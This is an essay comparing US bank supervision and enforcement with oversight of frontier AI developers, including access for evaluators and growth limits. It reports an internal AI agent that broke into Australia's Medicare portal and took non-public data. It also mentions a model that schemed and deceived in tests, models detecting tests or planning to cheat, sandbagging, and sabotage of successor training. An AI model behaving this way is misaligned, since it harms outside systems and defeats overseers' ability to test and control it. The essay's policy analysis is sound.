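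The main argument for secrecy is that it makes banks candid. A risk manager who thinks the bank has underestimated its losses is more likely to tell an examiner if the remark will not turn up in a newspaper or a shareholder lawsuit. Federal law also lets a bank give its supervisor a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else. Secrecy also guards against runs, because if a supervisor published a rating of 4, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisor was trying to prevent.

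Because of this secrecy, depositors and investors cannot act on what supervisors know, and outsiders cannot easily judge how well supervisors do their job. Eisenbach and colleagues counted about 1,540 findings, agreements and orders that supervisors issued to the largest firms in the New York district between January 2011 and November 2014. Only about 20 were formal actions, which the Fed usually publishes. The public learns about the rest mainly when a bank fails and the agencies review what went wrong.

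Some commenters on the CAMELS proposal suggested publishing composite ratings after 90 or 180 days. That would help outsiders compare the ratings with what happened next, although a rating of 4 from six months ago might still start a run. The FDIC's and OCC's 2026 proposals are more modest and would let banks and others disclose some confidential information without asking permission first, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

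AI evaluation is in some respects more open than bank supervision. When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report that describes the model and how it was tested. Anyone can read more about how a leading model performed in tests than about how any bank performed in its last examination.

The developer, however, largely controls what becomes public, and the evaluator often needs its permission to publish. A bank's examination report, by contrast, belongs to the supervisor, and the bank needs permission to release it. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI had required its communications and legal staff to review and approve the text. METR said this was not true of its other published reports, and explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Developers also lack the legal protection banks have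 when they share confidential legal advice with a supervisor. A developer that gives a private evaluator its lawyers' memo on a safety failure may lose the right to keep that memo out of court.

### What AI evaluators have been able to see

The developer usually chooses which version of the model outside evaluators test and how long they can test it. The depth of their access varies widely.

**Model outputs.** At a minimum, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 relied largely on this kind of access. METR did not see the model's internal reasoning, and it noted that it had relatively little time. Outputs are good evidence that a model can do something, such as when it writes attack code that works. They are much weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because the evaluator may have used poor prompts or the model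 may have performed below its ability.

**Versions without safeguards.** A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given UK AISI such versions, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, so that UK AISI could test those safeguards. The same month Anthropic said that CAISI and UK AISI had tested its models at several levels of protection, from none to full.

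Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide or summarise these reasoning traces for ordinary users. The traces sometimes show that a model has recognised a test or is planning to cheat. METR had access to them for GPT-5. OpenAI also answered questions about the model and its training that METR could not have settled by testing, so METR had to trust the company's answers.

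An evaluator who has a model's weights can retrain the model to bring out dangerous abilities, or study its internal workings directly. Developers of closed models very rarely give outsiders this access. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, so the US government can study the internal workings of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro more easily than those of most leading American models.

**Training data.** Training data could show whether a developer had trained a model on the questions in a safety test, or on material that taught it how to behave when it suspected it was being tested. Outside evaluators seldom see this data, and the public summaries that EU law requires are far too general to show either.

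Access to internal documents and staff comes closest to a bank examination. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR could read material that Anthropic left out of the public version. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had given two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to internal systems that year. Both companies invited the reviewers and were free not to invite them again.

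Too little time can spoil an evaluation even when the access is good. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the model's release on 5 February. Because the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test, Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. A bank examiner in Apollo's position would normally have extended the examination.

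The European Commission's powers to demand documents and models would remove some of these limits. But the AI Act's articles on information and evaluation do not mention questioning staff under oath, which American bank supervisors can do.

### Examining a company and testing a model

Even with complete access to a model, an evaluator could examine far less than a bank supervisor can. The Fed holds each bank responsible for identifying and managing its own risks, and its supervisors judge how well the bank does so. Supervisors taking the same approach to an AI developer would ask who has the authority to delay a release and whether that person has ever used it. They would also find out what happened to the last employee who reported an alarming test result, and whether the board heard about it.

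In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, either to the public or inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and eventually released a later version. Apollo learned about the model's behavior from its tests, but it could not have learned from them whether Anthropic's staff were already using the early version for their own work, what it had permission to do there, or who had decided that this was safe.

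Internal deployment makes such questions urgent, because a developer may use a model for months to write code and run experiments before any outsider sees it. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the one customers get. Even without a public release, the model could put subtle faults into the software that trains its successor, or a spy could steal it. Developers themselves provide the summaries of internal risk that California receives.

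An examiner with a bank supervisor's rights could look at how an AI developer uses its own models from day to day. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, propose something similar for AI systems that banks use. They want examiners to ask what limits the bank set on a system, how often the system reached them, how often staff overruled it, and how far its behaviour drifted. The same records would be useful inside an AI developer, where the user is often the company's own research team.

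There is a serious case for continuing to concentrate on models. Nobody fully understands how these systems work, so a well-run company with a diligent board could still build a dangerous one, and an examiner who spent three months reading committee minutes would miss it. Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem. In April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, the Fed told its examiners not to let procedures and documentation distract them from material financial risks. But bank examiners also test transactions when they need to. An AI examiner could likewise start with the developer's own safety tests and repeat any that gave surprising results or that a major decision depended on.

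### The security objection

Developers have a good reason to limit access. Each additional person or computer with access to a model's weights creates another way to steal them, and a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Government offices are also attractive targets. In 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed its officials' emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. An AI supervisor that kept frontier models on its own servers would be a far more valuable target than the OCC's email.

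The usual reply is that examiners can inspect the material on site instead of taking it away. According to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026), bank supervisors said in July 2026 that they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it on site, and would tell banks within 72 hours if their data was compromised. Someone examining an AI model could similarly work in a secure room at the developer, run tests on the company's machines and leave with only notes.

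Examiners would still know trade secrets, and a rival developer might offer them jobs, so the supervisor would need security clearances and rules on where staff could work next. Evaluators have secrets too. A good set of test questions loses much of its usefulness once the developer can train on it, and some tests for weapons risks draw on classified information. Running these tests on the developer's computers would also require safeguards to protect their contents from the developer.

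But the objection applies mainly to weights and training methods. An examiner can read incident logs, check who can override a safety team, and interview the head of security without seeing either. This kind of access is among the safest to give, and it is also what AI evaluators most conspicuously lack compared with bank examiners.

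## Ordering a practice to stop

When an American bank supervisor finds a fault, it can start with a written comment that the bank may ignore and escalate to an order that a federal court will enforce. It can issue that order even if the bank has broken no rule and lost no money.

Under the national banking law of the 1860s, the OCC could tell a bank to change a reckless practice, but its only legal remedy was to close the bank, and it could do that only if the bank had also broken one of the law's specific requirements. According to Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Congress later added powers between these two extremes, authorizing cease-and-desist orders and the removal of bank officials in 1966 and civil fines in 1978. By the government's account, officials in the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026 also went straight from a request to a shutdown.

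### The enforcement ladder

The table follows the OCC's practice under the standards it adopted in 2026. The other two federal agencies use similar steps.

| Step | Who decides | What the supervisor must show | Public? | Can a court enforce it? | How the bank can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Examiners | A weakness too small for an MRA | No | No | It can simply decline to act |
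| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Examiners | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or foreseeably could, or a substantive violation of banking law | No | No | Discussion with examiners, then an appeal inside the agency |
| Memorandum of understanding | The agency and the bank, by agreement | Usually, that the bank did not correct an MRA in time | Usually not | No | Refusing to sign, at the risk of a formal order |
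| Written agreement | The agency and the bank, by agreement | An unsafe or unsound practice, or a violation of law | Generally | Not directly, but a breach can justify an order or a fine | Refusing to sign, with the same risk |
| Cease-and-desist order | The agency, after a hearing or with the bank's consent | An unsafe or unsound practice, a violation of law, or a breach of a written agreement | Generally | Yes | A hearing before an administrative judge, then a federal appeals court |
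| Temporary order | The agency, before any hearing | That the practice is likely to cause insolvency or heavy losses, weaken the bank or hurt depositors before the hearing process ends | Generally | Yes | A federal district court, within ten days |
| Civil money penalty | The agency | A violation, or a reckless or knowing unsafe practice with aggravating effects | Generally | Yes | A hearing, then a federal appeals court |

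Under the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a manual for its staff, examiners should use the least intervention reasonably necessary and normally give the bank a chance to fix the problem before each escalation. They may skip steps in an emergency, such as when a bank is about to fail, and may move faster against large or complex banks.

Supervisors handle most faults with a matter requiring attention (MRA) and seldom take formal action. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) limits each MRA to one concern. The examiner must describe the concern and its cause, explain what could happen if the bank does nothing, and state what the bank must correct. The MRA also records who at the bank has promised to do the work and by when.

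The OCC and FDIC say that a bank must act on an MRA, but their final rule in the Federal Register (2026) also says that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. The agency therefore can't fine a bank merely for ignoring an MRA, but it can escalate to a stronger measure, and the underlying fault can count against the bank's rating. Banks can appeal within the agency, but *Why Supervise Banks?* (Menand, 2021) cites research showing that they hardly ever do, presumably in part because a bank that wins may face the same examiners the next year.

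A memorandum of understanding and a written agreement can contain the same promises, but only breaking the written agreement is itself a ground for a cease-and-desist order. In September 2025, for example, the OCC signed a written agreement with a national bank over unsafe or unsound practices in its anti-money-laundering controls. Orrick's *OCC announces enforcement actions for October 2025, including one formal agreement* (2025) reports that the bank's board had to adopt a programme covering risk management, strategic and capital planning, oversight of senior managers, and conflicts of interest.

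A cease-and-desist order can forbid a practice and require the bank to take corrective action. Menand notes that agencies can make banks claw back bonuses, halt dividends and sell assets. Wilfully violating the order is a ground for placing the bank in receivership. Most banks consent to an order before the hearing, and disputes seldom reach a court.

Fines for unsafe practices require more proof. The bank must have acted recklessly, and the practice must have formed part of a pattern of misconduct, caused the bank more than a minimal loss, or produced a gain. The statute allows fines of up to $25,000 a day, a limit the agencies raise for inflation. Higher fines apply if the bank acted knowingly and the loss or gain was substantial.

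### What "unsafe or unsound" means

The statute does not define an unsafe or unsound practice. The usual definition comes from a 1966 memorandum to Congress by John Horne, who chaired the agency supervising savings associations. It covers any action or failure to act that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that could, if continued, cause "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the deposit insurance funds.

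To meet the definition, a practice must be both imprudent and dangerous. Lending is always risky, so if danger were enough, a supervisor could punish a bank for making a sensible loan to a business that might fail. The danger requirement also keeps supervisors from punishing a bank merely for untidy paperwork.

The second half lets a supervisor act before a loss occurs, because Horne referred to *possible* consequences if the practice continued. The statute also covers a practice that the agency has reasonable cause to believe a bank is about to begin. A supervisor could therefore find a bank's lending unsafe if the bank kept making fixed-rate loans without working out what a rate rise would cost it, even while the loans were profitable and broke no rule.

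Courts have mostly left the definition to the agencies. In 1978 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress meant to entrust the "progressive definition and eradication" of such practices to the agencies' expertise. The next year the D.C. Circuit said judges should interpret the agencies' authority broadly.

Courts have also limited which practices a supervisor can order stopped. In 1981 the Fifth Circuit rejected an order against Gulf Federal, a savings association, in a dispute over how it calculated interest on its loans. The supervisor argued that unfair treatment of customers might cost the association public confidence. The court replied that this reasoning would allow "open-ended supervision", because the supposed danger had little to do with whether the association was financially sound. Later decisions have referred to abnormal risk to an institution's financial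 stability, or to threats to its financial integrity, but have not settled how serious the danger must be.

### How the agencies narrowed the standard

The OCC and FDIC proposed the first binding regulatory definition of an unsafe or unsound practice on 30 October 2025. They issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. Such a practice must still be imprudent, but now it must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues (a higher bar than Horne's "possible"), or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

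The threshold for an MRA is lower. The examiner need only show that material harm could reasonably be expected under current or foreseeable conditions. Examiners can also issue an MRA for a violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as those that are systemic or involve self-dealing.

The agencies refused to set a probability for "likely", although some commenters had suggested a threshold of 51%. They also applied the standard more strictly to big or complex banks, where a smaller proportionate loss can count as material. They dropped their plan to apply the new definition to individuals, because a loan officer at a giant bank could behave very badly without materially harming the bank. The older definition, based on Horne's, still applies to individual bankers.

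The Federal Reserve made a similar change through guidance to its staff. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) requires a "significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances, or significant harm that has already occurred, before staff issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) based on safety. Enforcement against an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", or abnormal harm that has already occurred. Abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant. If a bank finds a fault itself and promptly begins a reasonable repair, staff should by default give it an observation instead of an MRA.

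The Fed has also applied its new approach to old findings. In February, PYMNTS's *Fed Pivots Supervision Toward Core Financial Stability* cited a Reuters report that officials would review existing MRAs and downgrade some to observations. Campbell later reported that supervisors had closed or downgraded "a number of" MRAs.

Future Fed leaders could reverse this guidance fairly easily, whereas the OCC and FDIC would normally need a new public rulemaking to reverse their change. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) points out that neither change binds state supervisors. A New York state examiner may therefore write a formal finding where a federal examiner writes an observation.

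### The case for narrowing and the reply

Banks had complained for years that examiners issued too many MRAs and made inconsistent findings, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that MRAs are informal but often work as mandates. A confidential letter can oblige a bank to hire consultants and rebuild its computer systems, even though no one has publicly proposed a rule. One commenter on the proposal said that a high percentage of findings concerned nonfinancial risks. Jonathan Gould, who runs the OCC (2026), similarly argued that examiners and banks should put serious financial risks and violations ahead of concerns about policies and documentation. The OCC expects the change to save its banks more than $100 million a year.

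Opponents replied that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Opponents worried most about dangers that are improbable but enormous. Some said that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies answered that this did not match their experience. Others observed that a large bank can spread a problem to the rest of the system without suffering much itself. The agencies answered that risk to the whole system was a separate subject.

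Menand had already criticised an earlier attempt to limit supervisors' discretion. He argues that agencies retreated from judging banks' business practices in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and that this led to the worst financial crisis since the Depression. This attributes a lot to supervision, given that capital rules were also weak. Tarullo thinks supervision suffers when agency leaders adopt a light touch, but also that Congress has never said how safe banks should be, so examiners have no standard to guide them even under stricter leaders.

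The banks are probably right that supervisors had come to demand too much paperwork. But the agencies could have dealt with that by requiring every finding to identify a serious danger. They didn't also have to require that the danger be likely before they could call a practice unsafe. The agencies point out that the MRA standard still allows earlier action, and that an examiner could have used it in 2022 against a bank exposed to rising interest rates, but an MRA isn't an order. The OCC concedes that the narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of some risks, though it considers this unlikely.

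### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

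OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of agent training and evaluation runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

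Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations later that month and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*) and that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

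Suppose an American national bank had run the same agent, perhaps to research lending to hospitals. If an examiner had noticed beforehand that the bank's internal agents had unusually few safeguards, the examiner would have recorded this in a written supervisory observation. The bank would not have had to act on it, and examiners may not track whether a bank responds to an observation.

After the breach, the examiner might have written two MRAs, one about controls on the agents and one about the delays. The first could have required the bank to restrict the agents' internet access and to monitor them closely enough to catch an intrusion within hours. The second could have required a plan for notifying victims, with a deadline and a named executive responsible.

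If the bank had missed its deadlines, it would have committed to these repairs by signing a memorandum of understanding. A written agreement could have gone further by requiring the board to approve a programme for controlling agents and check its progress. The public would also normally have learned from the agreement that something was wrong.

A cease-and-desist order could have kept agents without safeguards off the open internet until tests showed that the new controls worked. It could also have required the bank to search its records for other intrusions and notify everyone affected. A temporary order could have imposed the internet ban at once. At the statute's $25,000 a day, a fine for the 83 days between the breach and the email would have come to about $2.1 million. The agency would have had to prove recklessness, though the possible breaches of other systems might have helped it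 show a pattern.

But under the 2026 standards, the bank might well have received only an observation. The new rule measures harm to the bank's own finances, and the damage was to Services Australia's systems. The rule's examples of serious cybersecurity faults involve attackers breaking into a bank rather than software escaping from one. Crowell & Moring notes that a breach could still count if it led to lawsuits, compensation or withdrawals by depositors, but an intrusion that exposed no personal data might lead to none of these. To issue a temporary order, the agency would have needed to show a likely threat to the bank or its depositors within months.

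Finding its own fault would also have helped the bank, at least at the Fed, where a prompt repair would probably have kept the matter to an observation.

As far as the public record shows, no authority ordered OpenAI to change anything. The company chose to search its old runs, write to Services Australia and offer a briefing. California's incident-reporting requirement mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably did not apply. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

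### What an order could cover at an AI developer

A release is the easiest of a developer's actions to describe in an order, and the European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model from its market. But a contested cease-and-desist case can take many months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. An order would last longer if it named a practice rather than a single model, such as releasing models with strong hacking skills before outsiders have tested their safeguards. For an open-weight model, the order would have to come before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. An AI supervisor would probably rely on temporary orders much more than bank supervisors do.

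Internal use is closer to the practices that banking orders address, because it is ongoing and the company can change it without shutting down. An order could forbid a developer to give agents both open internet access and reduced safeguards. It could also require the developer to have staff approve certain actions or to keep complete logs. The supervisor would then need to see those logs, since customers and outside testers could not tell whether the developer had complied.

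A training run is a harder case because the finished model does not exist yet, and tests of an early version may not show what it will be able to do. Stopping the run would also leave expensive computers idle, although the developer could save its progress and resume later. A supervisor would often do better to restrict the conditions of training, for example by barring a developer from letting models practise tasks on the live internet until it has shown it can contain them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of training and evaluation runs, so a supervisor that waited for a public release before acting would not have prevented it.

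Late incident reporting would be the simplest practice to prove. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document the Medicare breach and another 29 days to report it. A fixed deadline would handle such delays better than a debate about whether they were prudent. A broader standard would still be useful for conduct the rule's drafters had not foreseen, such as meeting the deadline by sending the report to an inbox where it might sit unread.

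### Prudence in a young industry

Horne could refer to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" because banking was an old business with a long history of examination. Frontier developers are still working out how to contain agents that can break into other people's computers. A developer ordered to stop a practice could fairly object that nobody had agreed on the standards it was accused of departing from.

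Banking does not have a complete list of standards either. One commenter on the 2025 proposal asked the OCC and FDIC to write one into the rule, but the agencies refused and left standards to examiners' judgment, based on "objective facts and sound reasoning". Those examiners, however, can compare about 3,700 banks. With only a handful of frontier developers, a common practice is weak evidence of prudence, because all of them may be skipping the same precaution to keep up with each other. The banking agencies reserve the right to find even a widespread practice imprudent, and an AI supervisor would need that right more.

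A supervisor could begin with what developers have already promised. If a company says in its safety plan that it monitors its internal agents but runs thousands of them unmonitored, it can't easily claim that it didn't know the standard. But a supervisor that relied only on such promises would encourage companies to make fewer of them, so it would also need some minimum requirements. Requiring companies to know what their agents have done to other people's systems seems a reasonable first one.

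For AI, the definition of danger would also have to include harm outside the company, because a developer could be extremely profitable while its models caused great harm to other people. The standard would also need a lower probability threshold than the new banking rule. If a practice had a 2% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people, that outcome would be unlikely, but the risk would certainly be abnormal. Horne's wording would cover it if the supervisor had some credible basis for the estimate.

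The Gulf Federal decision shows the danger of making this power too broad. The court could limit the supervisor because the supervisor's concern had to relate to the institution's financial soundness. An AI standard would also need a limit, such as covering only serious physical harm or major damage to other people's property and computer systems. Without one, an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could call it unsafe and order the company to change it.

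## Limiting growth

American bank supervisors can stop a bank from growing in two ways. The prompt corrective action statute restricts growth automatically when a bank runs short of capital. Supervisors can also impose an asset cap on a bank that has plenty of capital but has not fixed serious faults. Both limits apply to the bank's total assets. An AI developer has no equally obvious quantity to limit, and the closest thing to a growth limit in AI so far is a delay that Anthropic chose for itself.

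### Prompt corrective action

Congress passed the statute in December 1991, after supervisors had let many insolvent savings associations stay open during the 1980s. Its stated purpose, according to govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund. Growth matters because the owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose. They can take in more insured deposits and make risky loans, keeping the profits if the loans pay off and leaving the insurer with most of the losses if they don't.

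Supervisors sort banks into five categories, mostly by four ratios. Three compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a typical business loan counts in full and a Treasury bond counts as zero. These three ratios differ in what counts as capital. Common equity tier 1 (CET1) is mainly ordinary shareholders' money, tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as long-term debt that ranks behind the bank's other debts. The fourth, the leverage ratio, compares tier 1 capital with all assets, however safe. The thresholds below come from eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the OCC's rule for national banks.

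| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | CET1 | Leverage | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | May not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Must submit a recovery plan; may not grow until the supervisor accepts it |
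| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Supervisor must impose at least one further measure, such as a sale of shares or a cut in assets |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Needs FDIC permission for unusual transactions; normally closes within 90 days |

A bank counts as well capitalised or adequately capitalised only if it passes every test for that category. The largest banks must also meet a second leverage ratio.

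Suppose a bank has $10 billion of assets, $6 billion after risk weighting, and $620 million of capital, all of it common equity. Some of its business loans then go bad. Each write-off reduces the bank's capital and assets by the same amount.

| Losses so far | Capital | Total assets | Risk-weighted assets | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $620m | $10.00bn | $6.00bn | 10.3% | 6.2% | Well capitalised |
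| $100m | $520m | $9.90bn | $5.90bn | 8.8% | 5.3% | Adequately capitalised |
| $200m | $420m | $9.80bn | $5.80bn | 7.2% | 4.3% | Undercapitalised |
| $300m | $320m | $9.70bn | $5.70bn | 5.6% | 3.3% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $440m | $180m | $9.56bn | $5.56bn | 3.2% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

The growth limit applies after $200 million of losses, when the total capital ratio drops below 8% even though the leverage ratio is still acceptable. The bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to a limit. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank's average assets may not rise from one quarter to the next. The bank also generally can't buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. Once the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may grow only as the plan allows, and only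 if its ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough.

At this point the bank could get back to 8% by raising $44 million from investors or by selling about $550 million of business loans at book value. If it instead took in $500 million of new deposits and lent the money to businesses, its ratio would fall from 7.2% to 6.7%.

After $300 million of losses, the supervisor must do more. It can order the bank to shrink, give up a risky activity or dismiss executives, and the bank can't pay senior executives a bonus without permission.

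The statute lets the supervisor treat a bank as one capital category lower if it has an uncorrected bad rating for its management, asset quality, earnings or liquidity. The supervisor must first give the bank notice and a chance to be heard. An adequately capitalised bank with poor managers can therefore face the growth limit before it has lost enough money to trigger it. But the supervisor can't use this power to move a bank into the lowest category.

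### The Wells Fargo asset cap

Wells Fargo was profitable and well capitalised when the Federal Reserve capped its growth on 2 February 2018, so prompt corrective action did not apply. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank had also charged car-loan customers for insurance they did not need. The Fed concluded that the bank had pursued growth without building the controls to manage the resulting risks.

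The Fed used a cease-and-desist order to cap Wells Fargo's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The statute on such orders expressly lets supervisors restrict a bank's growth. The Fed measured compliance over two quarters so that a brief surge in deposits would not put the bank in breach. *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (Better Markets, 2025) quotes a statement by Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, that the bank would "not expand until it is able" to do so safely.

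To have the cap lifted, the bank had to make its board more effective and improve its company-wide programmes for compliance and operational risk (the risk of losses from faulty processes, people or systems). It also needed an independent review of the work (Wells Fargo, 2025). The order originally called for that review by the end of September 2018, but the bank missed the date by years.

Meanwhile, Wells Fargo had to limit its assets to stay under the cap. When a customer deposits $1 billion, a bank gains $1 billion of cash or other assets, so even a safe deposit uses up room under a cap. Wells Fargo turned away some large corporate deposits and sold its student loans, its asset-management business and a business that administers bonds for companies. In April 2020 the Fed let it exclude emergency pandemic loans to small businesses from the cap, which would otherwise probably have kept those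 loans from customers who had done nothing wrong.

The cost of the cap to Wells Fargo is hard to estimate. In 2018 the bank expected the cap to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million. The cost then grew as competitors expanded. Bank of America's assets increased by nearly half between the end of 2017 and early 2025. At that pace Wells Fargo would have added roughly $900 billion in assets, and at a typical 1% return those assets would have been earning it about $9 billion a year by then. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the industry's growth came from pandemic deposits that earned little, and Wells Fargo might have lost customers over its scandals anyway.

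The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after reviewing the bank's improvements and the outside assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order lasted until March 2026. By then, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bank had completed two outside reviews and shown that its improvements had made its risk management effective.

A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists cases against the bank that came after the cap, including one over fraud on the payment service Zelle and a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interests. A growth limit keeps a badly run bank from getting bigger while it fixes its problems, but the bank can still mistreat the customers it already has.

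### The TD Bank asset cap

In October 2024 the OCC capped the size of the two American retail banks owned by TD, a Canadian group. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) records that since at least 2020 the bank had processed hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions with clear signs of highly suspicious activity. Some of the money came from drug trafficking. TD pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid more than $3 billion in penalties.

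The cap limits the subsidiaries' combined assets to their level on 30 September 2024, which TD Bank Group (2024) put at $434 billion. It does not apply to the group's investment bank or its businesses outside the United States. The order also requires OCC consent for new branches, new markets and many new products. Before paying a dividend, the board must certify that the bank has put enough money and staff into correcting its failings.

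If TD misses the deadline for repairs, the OCC can go further than a fixed cap and make it cut its assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of non-compliance. For a bank with $434 billion of assets, the first cut could reach about $30 billion. Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, had warned in a January 2023 speech that the agency would consider growth limits for banks that did not fix known faults on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*.

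TD responded by shrinking parts of its American business to make room for more profitable lending, such as credit cards and small-business loans. American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap* reported that TD expected to lose about $1.5 billion on the restructuring. In the second quarter of TD's 2026 financial year, its American bank earned $595 million, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*.

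The cap still appears to be in force. The OCC will lift it only after TD complies with the order, and the bank expects to finish its repair work in 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that TD spent $561 million on the American repairs this year. The bank still hopes to open 100 branches by the end of 2028, if regulators approve.

### Why banks work to escape a cap

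A bank pays a fine once, and may treat it as a business expense if the misconduct was profitable enough. A cap on its growth costs it money every day, and the cost rises as its competitors grow. The cap stays until the bank has made the required changes and convinced the supervisor that it has, and the bank can't pay to have it lifted sooner.

A supervisor can impose a cap, like any cease-and-desist order, without finding that the bank has lost money. The OCC's narrower 2026 definition of an unsafe or unsound practice would probably not have protected TD, because TD had also broken several anti-money-laundering rules.

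It is less clear how much a cap speeds up a bank's repairs. Wells Fargo took more than seven years to get its cap lifted, a long time for a bank whose wish to grow supposedly gave it a strong reason to fix its problems. Its faults were extensive and the Fed set a high standard for lifting the cap, but nobody can observe how quickly it would have fixed them without one.

A cap also limits the amount of a bank's assets but not their riskiness. Both banks responded by giving up assets that earned little. The safest assets usually earn the least, so a capped bank has a reason to hold riskier ones. Capital requirements limit how much risk it can add, because riskier loans require more capital.

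### What a supervisor could limit at an AI developer

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for "pacing" AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability arrives (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Leicht complains that nobody knows what this would involve in practice (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). A supervisor would have at least five quantities it could choose to limit.

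The EU and California already set legal thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can work it out from its chips and how long they ran, and an inspector could check the figure against chip purchases and electricity bills. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but a developer can make a fairly small model dangerous by giving it extra training in hacking or by training it on a stronger model's answers. It is also unclear what counts as training. Developers now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes. These attempts look much like ordinary use, so a developer might leave them out of its total.

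Inference compute is the computing power a developer uses to run a finished model, and the developer's records would show the amount fairly accurately. Limiting it would restrict how many agents could work at once, which would help if the danger came from thousands of them searching for software flaws. It would do little to stop one user who needs one good answer about a pathogen. It could also backfire, since a developer that couldn't serve more customers would have spare chips for research into stronger models. The limit also wouldn't cover other people's use of a model whose weights have been released, because the developer can't control how much they run it.

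Users are the easiest to count. Stopping a developer from taking new customers would have a commercial effect similar to an asset cap, because the developer would lose revenue every day. The Commerce Department went further in June 2026 and let only named organisations use Mythos 5. The number of users is a reasonable guide to common, individually small harms such as bad medical advice, but a poor guide to catastrophic misuse. A developer could get around the limit by selling to one reseller with a million customers, or to one company that runs ten thousand agents from a single account. Investors in frontier developers are paying partly for future models, so a developer might tolerate lost sales better than a bank would, provided its research could continue.

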